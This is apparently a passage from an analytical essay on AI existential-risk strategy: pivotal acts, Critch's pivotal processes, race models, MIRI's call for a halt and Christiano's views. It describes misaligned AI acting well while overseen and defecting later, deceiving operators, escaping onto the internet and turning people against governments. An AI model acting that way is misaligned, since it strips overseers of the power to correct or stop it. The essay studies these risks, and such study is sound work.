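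The race models support markovial and Dakara's point that nobody has a reason to skip alignment when it has no disadvantage. The countries in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cut alignment only because it slows them down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster disappears as the disadvantage of taking precautions approaches zero, however many teams there are and however much they dislike one another. An alignment method might even give its users an advantage, since customers would pay for reliable obedience. A reader discussing the Armstrong model in *AI arms race* also suggested that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world.

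The leader would also have a reason to give its alignment method away, since a disaster caused by a rival's AI could destroy the leader too. AI capabilities have spread rapidly, which suggests that a useful alignment technique would also spread quickly. Companies that work hard to copy each other's models would be unlikely to ignore a free way to make their own more reliable.

This argument applies only if "solved" means that the method for aligning AI is public and free, even for the most powerful systems anyone can build. It is not enough for one developer to be able to align its own AI, or for everyone to be able to do so at a substantial cost. If every powerful system came out aligned no matter how people built it, the argument would be unnecessary, because there would be nothing to adopt.

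If an alignment method were public and free, builders who understand the danger would probably rarely skip safety to save time. Skipping safety is a large part of the problem, and Dynomight's argument is much weaker without it. Mistakes and malice would remain. Self-interested builders would also want AI that obeys them, so they would adopt intent alignment much more readily than they would give AI good values.

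The greatest difficulty is that builders may not notice that their AI is misaligned. They would fix an AI that ignored instructions or broke things, but a misaligned AI might behave well while people could still correct it and stop once they couldn't. Its builder could believe that a cheaper method had worked as well as the real solution, and would then have no commercial reason to switch. Self-interest would spread the real solution only if builders also had a reliable way to tell it from methods that only appear to work.

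## Must the first aligned system be used to stop all the others?

Some builders may never adopt a working alignment method, and others may wrongly believe they have. The company with the aligned system could use it to stop both groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that whoever first builds AGI must do something like this, or a later AI will kill everyone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch also expects a later AI to be deadly if nobody prevents it, but he thinks a company planning to stop its rivals by force makes a disaster more likely.

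### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, for which he wrote many of the articles on AI, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The term once also covered existential catastrophes, which make a large negative difference over the same span, so building an AI that wiped out humanity would have counted. But researchers repeatedly lacked a precise word for winning moves, and by late 2021 they were using the term only for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a win or by making one far more likely.

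Arbital calls the term "guarded" because people have a motive to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making a superhuman AI safe is hard, so an applicant proposes a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even if all of this is true, the paper would have a tiny effect on the arms race compared with other influences. With a guarded definition, the funder can reply that some effect is not enough.

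The same test excludes some great achievements. Arbital's examples are curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Neither would be pivotal, because the problem of aligning AI would remain.

Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. The dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if it is good for humanity and black if it is disastrous, and the other cards are lesser AI systems. A card that slowed the deal by 1 percent would not change the outcome. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but still not pivotal. One that raised the share of red aces among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. A joker that kept every ace from appearing would also change the outcome completely, though not necessarily for the better, since it would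 block the red aces too.

An AI might improve humanity's chances by copying human researchers into computers. In Arbital's example, its makers forbid it to model human minds in detail, but it can build a device that scans brains and runs them as software. They use it to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years of thinking time per day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but the copying is pivotal because they would no longer be racing everyone else at equal speed and would have time to check their work.

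Someone who looks only for pivotal acts could overlook a plan made of many modest improvements. Eighty cards that each added one percentage point would together raise the odds as much as the single card that takes them from 10 to 90 percent, yet none of the eighty would be pivotal. Arbital treats even a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technology as a borderline case of a pivotal act, although such a government could presumably stop most dangerous AI projects.

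### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Most concern the difficulty of alignment, but a few near the start concern other developers, and Yudkowsky uses these to argue that the first aligned system must do something drastic.

AI capability spreads because GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI, are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Weaker and weaker actors, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, will follow. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would gain time, but weaker actors would still eventually become able to destroy the world unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

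Yudkowsky argues that a cautious developer would not solve the problem by building only a weak system. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but building one does not keep Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. The leading developer therefore has to do something large enough to prevent such a disaster while few others have AGI.

Yudkowsky then argues that no system able to do this can be safe merely because it is weak. People who want to stop dangerous AI can't do so now, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. They would need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and a system that powerful could do enormous harm if its aims were wrong. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts." The operators would have to run an AI that could kill everybody and rely on its design to keep it from doing so. He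 compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

When people ask what such an act would look like, Yudkowsky usually says "burn all GPUs". He does not recommend this, because an AI would have to find chips all over the world, in every kind of environment, and aligning a system for such a complicated job would be needlessly hard. He uses the example to indicate a level of power slightly above what a developer would need to stop someone else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He considers an alignment proposal inadequate if it could not make a system of about that power safe.

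Every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public is willing to consider, so defending one would be politically difficult. He does not advocate the one in his example, so it also lets him discuss the scale of the task without defending a plan.

Yudkowsky would want a minimal pivotal act, the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that is still powerful enough. He and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed what it might be in an online conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky said that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that they would have to act in that time. Ngo suggested having the AGI make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than a feat of engineering, because the system would have to write AI code and model human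 psychology in great detail. He hoped for a system that mostly avoided thinking about dangerous subjects unless it absolutely needed to.

Ngo also asked about an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems could somehow save the world, this would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. AI systems can now prove major theorems, but proving theorems does not stop anyone from building a misaligned AI.

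Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts works well when the obstacle is a determined opponent, but less well when it is doubt. If rivals are careless because they don't believe in the danger, good evidence might change their minds, and an AI could help produce that evidence without being stronger than the rivals' systems. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of setting a chatbot loose on Twitter to improve public debate, and he is probably right that this would stop nobody, but it is one of the weakest forms persuasion could take. An AI might also do, at enormous scale, things that people know how to do but are too few to do themselves. His confidence that no weak act exists rests partly on a small community's failure to find one, and his definition excludes any combination of measures that work only together.

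The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restates the argument more plainly in *On AGI Ruin*, saying that AGI will arrive mostly on schedule, whether or not anyone has made it safe, unless a pivotal act stops it. This version depends heavily on the political prediction that nothing short of a pivotal act can change the schedule.

### How much time one act would buy

Destroying the world's GPUs once would not be enough, because factories could make more. If the stock of AI chips had been doubling every year, and the factories survived and kept expanding at the same pace, they would replace the entire stock within a year. If they only matched the previous year's output, replacing it would take two years. Destroying the factories too would gain more time, but engineers would still know how to rebuild them, and governments would have strong reasons to pay for it. Those governments would also regard the attacker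 as an enemy, so the next AI race might be between armed states.

Developers could also turn to ordinary computer processors. Suppose these are 20 times less efficient for training AI, while better hardware and software halve the cost of training a given system every 16 months. The cost would return to its old level after 4.3 halvings, or just under six years. The delay could be longer, because much of the past progress depended on researchers using GPUs to run many experiments cheaply.

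The GPU example makes more sense if the AI keeps destroying the chips for as long as necessary. But then its operators would be enforcing a law on every country indefinitely, against armies that want to stop them. That would be hard to distinguish from founding a world government, and would make them close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. This weakens the hope for a minimal act, because a system that polices the world for decades needs far more alignment than the relatively small amount that may be enough for one that does a limited job and switches off.

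A short delay can still be pivotal if somebody has a way to use it. A month would give Arbital's fifty researchers, running at 10,000 times normal speed, more than 800 years to work. Without a plan for using the time, the developer only postpones the deadline, and may have less trust and more enemies when it arrives.

### Critch's objection

Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction if its makers did not align it very carefully. If a careful first developer lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AGI that causes extinction, so the first developer should use its own AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world", not the developer, lets the other projects continue. He thinks the conclusion does not follow,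 because the developer does not have to act alone.

Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible or worrying, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. The company would then not need to use an extremely powerful AI to impose its own rule at the last minute.

Much of his case concerns the years before any attack. A company that plans to shut down its competitors by force must hire people who will tolerate the plan, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the company grows and people come and go, employees will begin to distrust one another. If the company builds a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down or prepare a defense, and they may act rashly.

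If competitors expect the winner to control the future, they will also race harder, partly to apply their own theories of how to make AI safe. Departing staff will spread word of the plan, and people at other companies will fear being hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them more desperate and more willing to take risks. The AGI that carries out the attack might also be deceiving its operators.

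A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, uses a game to model how such plans affect racing. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate. An accelerated project causes a catastrophe with probability p, and both developers value a catastrophe at −1. If neither accelerates, both get 0. A developer gets u₁ for building the first friendly AI and a smaller amount, u₂, if the other builds it.

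Suppose the winner can immediately take control of all other AI development. Then the world runs the risk only once, even if both accelerate, and each developer can expect

(1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p.

A developer who holds back while the other accelerates gets (1 − p)u₂ − p. This is always less than it would get by accelerating too, because u₂ is smaller than u₁. So if one developer accelerates, the other does best to do the same, however great the danger.

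If the winner cannot stop the other project, the world runs the risk twice when both accelerate. Each developer's expected payoff then falls to (1 − p)²(u₁ + u₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]. Holding back while the other accelerates is now better if

p > (u₁ − u₂)/(2 + u₁ + u₂).

With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, this threshold is about 14 percent. If each developer settles on one choice, the stable outcomes and their total chances of catastrophe are:

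| Risk from each project (p) | Winner can stop the other project | Winner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both accelerate: 10% | Both accelerate: 19% |
| 20% | Both accelerate: 20% | One accelerates: 20% |
| 60% | Both accelerate: 60%, or neither does: 0% | Neither accelerates: 0% |

When each project carries a 60 percent risk, a credible pivotal act makes a suicidal race possible, because each developer would rather gamble than let the other win. When the risk is 10 percent, a credible pivotal act roughly halves the danger, because the winner stops the other project from taking the same risk. So the game supports Critch's worry about racing only if developers see the danger as high. The game also assumes that racing doesn't make either project more careless, and if it does, as Critch expects, his case is stronger. But companies already have commercial reasons to race, so one company's plan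 for a pivotal act might add little to the pressure.

Critch does want humanity to be able to shut down dangerous machines. He favors developing ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI had escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He prefers this to explosives, which would do more damage nearby. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build this capability themselves. Similarly, many people would accept police breaking down a door but object if a company trained its staff to break down competitors' doors.

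Someone could agree with Critch about planning and still hold that a developer who unexpectedly found a safe way to prevent an imminent catastrophe should use it. But a company is unlikely to have this ability by chance. It would need suitable tools and people willing to use them, and preparing these would alarm everyone else.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and says aligned AI could greatly reduce the risk without any single act being pivotal. He argues that a lab with enough force to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly those states would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

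Christiano agrees that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he thinks its odds are much better than the odds Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving by any route. Even a policy with poor odds is better than building an extremely powerful AI that, by Yudkowsky's own account, will almost certainly kill everyone. Preferring the pivotal act makes sense only if one is extremely confident that ordinary politics will fail, and Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

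### Pivotal processes

In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but draws the opposite lesson: if any single act powerful enough to save the world is also dangerous, that is a reason not to have one actor attempt it.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it in their own territory. Critch leaves open whether this system would be enough to make the world safe. He argues that many actors could bring about a change of this size piece by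 piece, without a sudden upheaval and while frightening one another less, but he does not predict that they will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are scary. His questions are fair, since a process that ends with inspectors in every data center also needs somebody who can overrule a state that objects. But how the inspection system is created matters, because states that help design it can insist on limits, which they could not do if a company presented them with a finished one.

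The immune system also poses technical difficulties. A commenter on the essay pointed out that imprecise detectors will either shut down harmless machines or miss rogue ones. Precise detectors would probably need constant updates to recognize new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write the updates. Another commenter, who designs secure computer systems, thought that engineers could greatly limit what an attacker could do, and suggested that a human review every alarm before the system acted. Even so, a false alarm could mean disabling equipment in another country, so the system would also need diplomacy.

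Rob Bensinger of MIRI objects to limiting the search to processes. He expects that someone will need to take fairly sudden, local action, though perhaps less extreme than melting every GPU. He worries that errors are harder to spot in a plan with many steps and actors, and that committees would slow down the careful project while careless ones catch up. He also distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it, using the example of US regulators who restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. They reduced the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, if developers refused to attempt pivotal acts, each might be less likely to cause a disaster, but the world as a whole could become less safe.

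Another commenter answered that the search for pivotal acts excludes useful gradual changes, such as a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. Suppose it works, and each year a fifth of the remaining careless developers change their ways. After ten years about 11 percent would still be careless, which would be a great improvement. But 64 percent would still be careless after two years, and that is the most time the first AGI developers have if Yudkowsky is right. Even 11 percent could be too many if one misaligned system is enough to kill everyone.

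### If society does not act

Critch's alternative requires outsiders to cooperate, and several readers of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* doubted they would. One wrote that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organizations are not worried about extinction from AI. Telling these people that the United Nations should handle the problem does not help, the commenter argued, if they cannot make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter added. On this view, supporters of pivotal acts have considered regulation and are pessimistic about it. Another reader suspected that some founders of AI safety research underrate governments because of their libertarian background.

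Skeptics in 2022 compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Scientists had shown that the results could be frightening, and people had proposed many rules, but governments had not banned the work. AI might be harder to restrict, because it is far more profitable and its dangers are less familiar than those of a plague. But governments might also take AI more seriously, because a demonstration that an AI could overthrow a state would threaten the people in power in a way that most pathogen research does not.

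Another reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and a leader who had already united the world would need no powerful AI. Since neither is plausible, any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed this point, which suggests that the more help a developer can get from governments, the less powerful an AI it needs and the less it has to rely on alignment working at the most dangerous levels of capability.

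Nate Soares of MIRI responds to the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since none exists, he thinks the responsibility for preventing a catastrophe falls on whichever group is in a position to do it. But he thinks it would be wrong for that group to decide what happens afterward. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their moral beliefs permanently, and expects later generations to find ours inadequate too.

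Soares therefore separates ending the danger from choosing the future. He thinks the developers should stop anyone from destroying the world with AGI, then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. With the immediate danger gone, humanity could take as long as it liked to answer them. He is fairly optimistic that the developers would do this. He says the serious alignment researchers he knows already want to, and people competent and sane enough to solve alignment are more likely to understand why they should.

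His reply shows that a pivotal act need not be a bid for permanent rule, but outsiders could not easily check the developers' intentions beforehand and might have no way to hold them to a promise afterward. The researchers Soares trusts may also not be the ones giving the orders. If the system obeys its operator, the company's leaders or a government that has taken control of the project would decide whether to give up power. If Seth Herd is right about the motives of such people, they may not want to give it up, and nobody could overrule them.

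## How hard do MIRI and others think each step is?

Yudkowsky accepts a dangerous plan because he thinks the alternatives are almost certain to fail. His critics may think that alignment is easier than he does, that stopping other developers is easier, or both. A simple product keeps these opinions apart:

P(success) = P(alignment) × P(prevention given alignment)

P(alignment) is the chance that somebody learns to align very powerful AI before a misaligned system takes over. The other factor is the chance that, once somebody has learned this, nobody else's misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

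Suppose an alignment pessimist gives alignment a 20 percent chance and prevention 90 percent, so the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. A prevention pessimist who gives alignment 90 percent and prevention 20 percent gets the same total. They are equally worried but have opposite priorities. Ten more percentage points on alignment would raise the alignment pessimist's total to 27 percent, while ten more on prevention would raise it only to 20 percent. For the prevention pessimist it is the other way around. This assumes ten points are equally hard to gain on either factor, so someone who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless may have good reason to work on something else.

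The product leaves out one way to survive, in which nobody learns to align superintelligence but nobody builds it. If the alignment pessimist gave this a 10 percent chance whenever alignment failed, the chance of survival would rise by 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points, to 26 percent.

The product also assumes that people would know whether they had succeeded. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) separates "safety progress", which is close to alignment, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. He adds "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a new system would be. Without it, a developer could mistake a failure for a success, and a government might not know when to step in.

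### Yudkowsky's low bar and the first critical try

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety or for an AI with exactly human values. He thinks anyone who could build such an AGI could probably reduce the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort, because almost all the difficulty is in getting any real chance of survivors.

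The bar for safety is low, but the system must be powerful enough to do the pivotal task. A developer with such a system would already have a tool for stopping everyone else. So most of Yudkowsky's pessimism falls under the alignment factor, including some that other people would count under prevention. Someone who called today's obedient chatbots "aligned" could put the alignment factor near 100 percent and still be just as pessimistic overall.

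Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He says that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to ReLU, a function used in neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass a training signal poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to ReLU, which is far simpler and works much better. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has similarly simple solutions, but that nobody will find them in time.

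The lack of time matters so much because of what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". People can experiment on weak systems, see them fail and fix them. But at some level of ability, a misaligned system could kill everyone, for instance by designing microscopic machines or by breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. From then on, nobody would survive to learn from a serious mistake. He thinks humanity would solve alignment within a century if it had unlimited retries. He says that a deadline or a limit of one try would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards on its own, and he thinks humanity faces both.

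*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with an analogy. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, so you test him first as mock dictator of your town. You learn little from his good behavior there, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. As the country's dictator, he could be tempted to order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a different temptation from any he faced in the town. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it had a chance to take over, but the AIs they most need to test are the ones they can't fool.

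In a second analogy from the supplement, aliens offer Earth great wealth for delivering a package to another star and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed a huge number of tests but would fail at close to the speed of light. The only warnings are small oddities, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

These analogies make a good case that no amount of testing can guarantee the behavior of a system that could take over, but they don't show how likely failure is. The supplement notes that engineers have sometimes succeeded on the first try when they had a strong theory, as with space probes. So the argument depends on how good the theory of alignment will be by the time someone has to rely on it, and researchers disagree about that.

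### Bensinger's weak claims about society

In 2023 Rob Bensinger argued that predictions of AI catastrophe rest mostly on strong claims about AI, namely that alignment and deployment are both difficult and strange. The claims about people can be weak, though people often assume that such predictions require a very low opinion of humanity. One of his examples of a weak claim is that if fifty random large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. With so many companies, that is likely even if each one would probably refuse.

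Bensinger's pessimism about alignment rests partly on a comparison with ordinary software, where secure and reliable versions of complex programs usually come long after versions that merely work. He thinks AI developers would be trying to make their systems secure and reliable in a hurry, without being able to read the systems' inner workings. Much of his pessimism is about timing. In 2023 he thought AGI might well be five or fifteen years away, and said he would be outright optimistic if he learned it was 200 years away.

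He accepts that views about society still matter. For example, two people with different views on how readily the heads of large technology companies would take risks might disagree about whether a careful project would have eight or twelve months to perform a pivotal act.

Bensinger's example is convincing about the fifty companies, but a catastrophe also requires that nobody stops them from getting dangerous AGI. To support this, he relies on another claim he considers modest, that humanity doesn't reliably increase its effort to match the size and strangeness of a problem. This is true of humanity's record in general, but a few governments could restrict AI without being consistently wise. The claim that they will fail to do so is therefore stronger than the claim that one company in fifty will be reckless.

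### Why MIRI turned to seeking a halt

MIRI spent about two decades on the technical side of alignment. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought governments would have to make an effort on the scale of the Second World War to gain significant time, and he predicted that they would come nowhere near it. He later became somewhat less pessimistic. The researcher Carl Shulman had pointed out that advanced AI chips have only one supply chain, which depends on a single company, ASML, for the machines that print them. Yudkowsky thought this might make it possible to control the chips with international cooperation closer to the level of the First World War.

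In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. Bensinger's reading was that even a shutdown would leave humanity in enormous danger, but with a chance of survival that was no longer tiny and might be 10% or more. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. They could easily see alignment taking several generations of researchers. They don't think a well-funded crash program would help enough, because too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and many people would have strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their own ideas were.

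This reverses the order of the two steps in the pivotal-act plan. MIRI now wants governments to stop everyone first, because researchers would need far longer to solve alignment than they would have during the race. MIRI also rejects the hope that the right people could build superintelligence first, because it thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, no matter who built it.

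An organization can take this position while being pessimistic about politics. Suppose, again only for illustration, that researchers have a 2 percent chance of aligning superintelligence within a few years, and a 60 percent chance if a halt gives them several decades. If a halt has only a 10 percent chance of happening, trying for one would still give a 6 percent chance of alignment. That is three times the hurried route's chance of success, even if prevention afterward were certain to work.

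Even after a halt, somebody would eventually have to make the first critical try by running a system that could kill everyone. The extra decades would help only if researchers could greatly improve their theories without building such a system and the field got better at recognizing good ideas.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team draft their preferred policy, a treaty led by the United States and China. They expect that the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but say that the political will does not exist. A cautious country cannot prevent the premature creation of superintelligence alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United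 States and China that was not enforced on other countries would probably gain a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues also point to dangers from AI as a capable tool, including wars, new biological weapons, mass surveillance and economic upheaval. They think humanity could probably survive these, whereas misaligned superintelligence could end humanity. But a system that did exactly what its operator wanted could contribute to all these dangers, so they would remain even if researchers solved alignment quickly. A halt would also give governments more time to address them, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support it. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) gives a longer list of problems that would remain, including the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and moral mistakes.

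### Christiano in 2022 and in 2026

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky begins with a long list of agreements. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Such systems might exist soon, before most experts agreed they were dangerous, and the world might respond badly even after that. He also thought much of what people called alignment research did not address the main difficulties.

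Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn a lot before then by building small models of alignment failures, running experiments and using ordinary research and development methods. But nothing, he said, forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead. He concluded that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. In terms of the product, Christiano attributes part of Yudkowsky's low chance of alignment to a low chance that institutions will insist on it.

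Christiano's other main objection was about the pace of progress. Yudkowsky often describes one system suddenly becoming able to overpower humanity. Christiano expected AI to improve itself as human researchers improve it, through a great deal of ordinary research, and to get better at this gradually. He argued that because developers reward systems for doing impressive things, an AI that could design microscopic machines would come after others that had done things nearly as impressive.

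Some of the earlier systems could help with alignment. Christiano argued that by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, an AI may not be able to either. But even during rapid self-improvement, human researchers wouldn't have to solve everything unaided at their usual speed.

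Christiano opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

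In an interview the following week, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead without serious precautions. If developers did not slow down, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he gives a superintelligence arriving that soon a more than 30 percent chance of taking over.

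Recent evidence of faster progress had changed his mind about the timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

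Christiano has not simply adopted Yudkowsky's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks the world Christiano describes is, apart from the dates, close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. Gradual progress can still be very fast, so a superintelligence within a year would not contradict what Christiano wrote in 2022. Christiano still hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors, but he now relies more on that hope because he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

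Christiano's numbers are not directly comparable with MIRI's. MIRI puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent, with no time limit, while Christiano gives about even odds of a takeover within three years and considers it only reasonably likely that many people would die in one. Still, the chance of catastrophe he gives for development at full speed is easily high enough to justify slowing down.

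He has also become more specific about prevention. In the interview he worried that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety, somebody would steal the AI or the methods behind it. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better. Constantin reports that he expected this to take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he expects AI itself to speed up progress.

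A misaligned AI could make prevention harder by dividing the people trying to stop it. In the Toronto lectures, Christiano said such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. So the political step may have to come before a dangerous AI can interfere with it.

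### The case that prevention is harder or more neglected

Some people who study existential risk think regulation deserves more attention than alignment. In a 2023 version of their argument, no leading AI company seems to be planning a pivotal act, so even if one of them aligned its AGI, regulation would still have to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. Regulators who could keep nearly everyone from building advanced AI could also stop the leading companies, which would remove the danger without anyone solving alignment.

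One possible exception to the argument is that aligned systems might protect people from misaligned ones indefinitely, if defending turns out to be easier than attacking. The author thinks it probably won't be, and that good enough regulation is more likely than an aligned superintelligence that arrives in time and performs a pivotal act.

This amounts to saying that P(prevention given alignment) is so low that better alignment hardly raises the product. But it is too strong to conclude that aligning one AGI would not reduce existential risk at all. The leading company's own system might kill everyone, and it is probably the first that could, so aligning it removes a real danger even if five rivals remain. An aligned AGI could also help inspectors find secret projects, as one reader suggested.

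Regulation and alignment are hard to separate in practice, too. Regulators who let a few trusted companies continue would need to know whether those companies' systems were aligned. Banning everyone would avoid this, but governments would have to maintain the ban until alignment was solved, while the economic and military rewards for breaking it grew.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers both problems central. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that even if somebody knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack political institutions to prevent its abuse. A company might use it to capture its government, a government might use it to oppress its people, or a country might use it to dominate the others. He adds that somebody must also prevent accidents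 with AGI everywhere on the planet. He calls these challenges together the coordination problem.

Bengio observes that if people coordinated perfectly, they would not strictly need to solve alignment, because they could agree not to run any experiment with a significant risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI. Solving alignment would not remove the need for coordination, as the example of the five rivals showed. Bengio still considers alignment research urgent and wants a massive collective effort on it. Perfect coordination is not available, and he notes that laws, agencies and treaties can take decades to set up, while nobody can rule out that AGI will arrive sooner.

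The table sets these positions beside those of Karnofsky and Herd.

| Author | Date | Aligning very powerful AI | Preventing others' misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | Possible in principle, but not on course to happen in time | Requires a pivotal act by the first developer |
| Bensinger | 2023 | Very hard, especially within 15 years | Very hard, since one reckless company is enough |
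| MIRI | 2025 | Could take generations | Requires a worldwide halt, which lacks political support |
| Christiano | 2022 | Hard, but experiments and AI assistance will help | Politics is a long shot, but better than a pivotal act |
| Christiano | 2026 | No current approach has better than even odds | Weak security makes it risky to slow down later |
| Advocates of regulation first | 2023 | Unlikely to come in time and also lead to a pivotal act | Difficult, but the better bet |
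| Bengio | 2024 | Unsolved | Also unsolved, and needs new institutions |
| Karnofsky | 2022 | Developers may have to act without knowing how safe their AI is | Labs had little idea what to do; monitoring, security and defensive AI could help |
| Herd | 2024 | Obedient AGI looks achievable | Doubtful, since those in charge may not dare to act |

### What they disagree about

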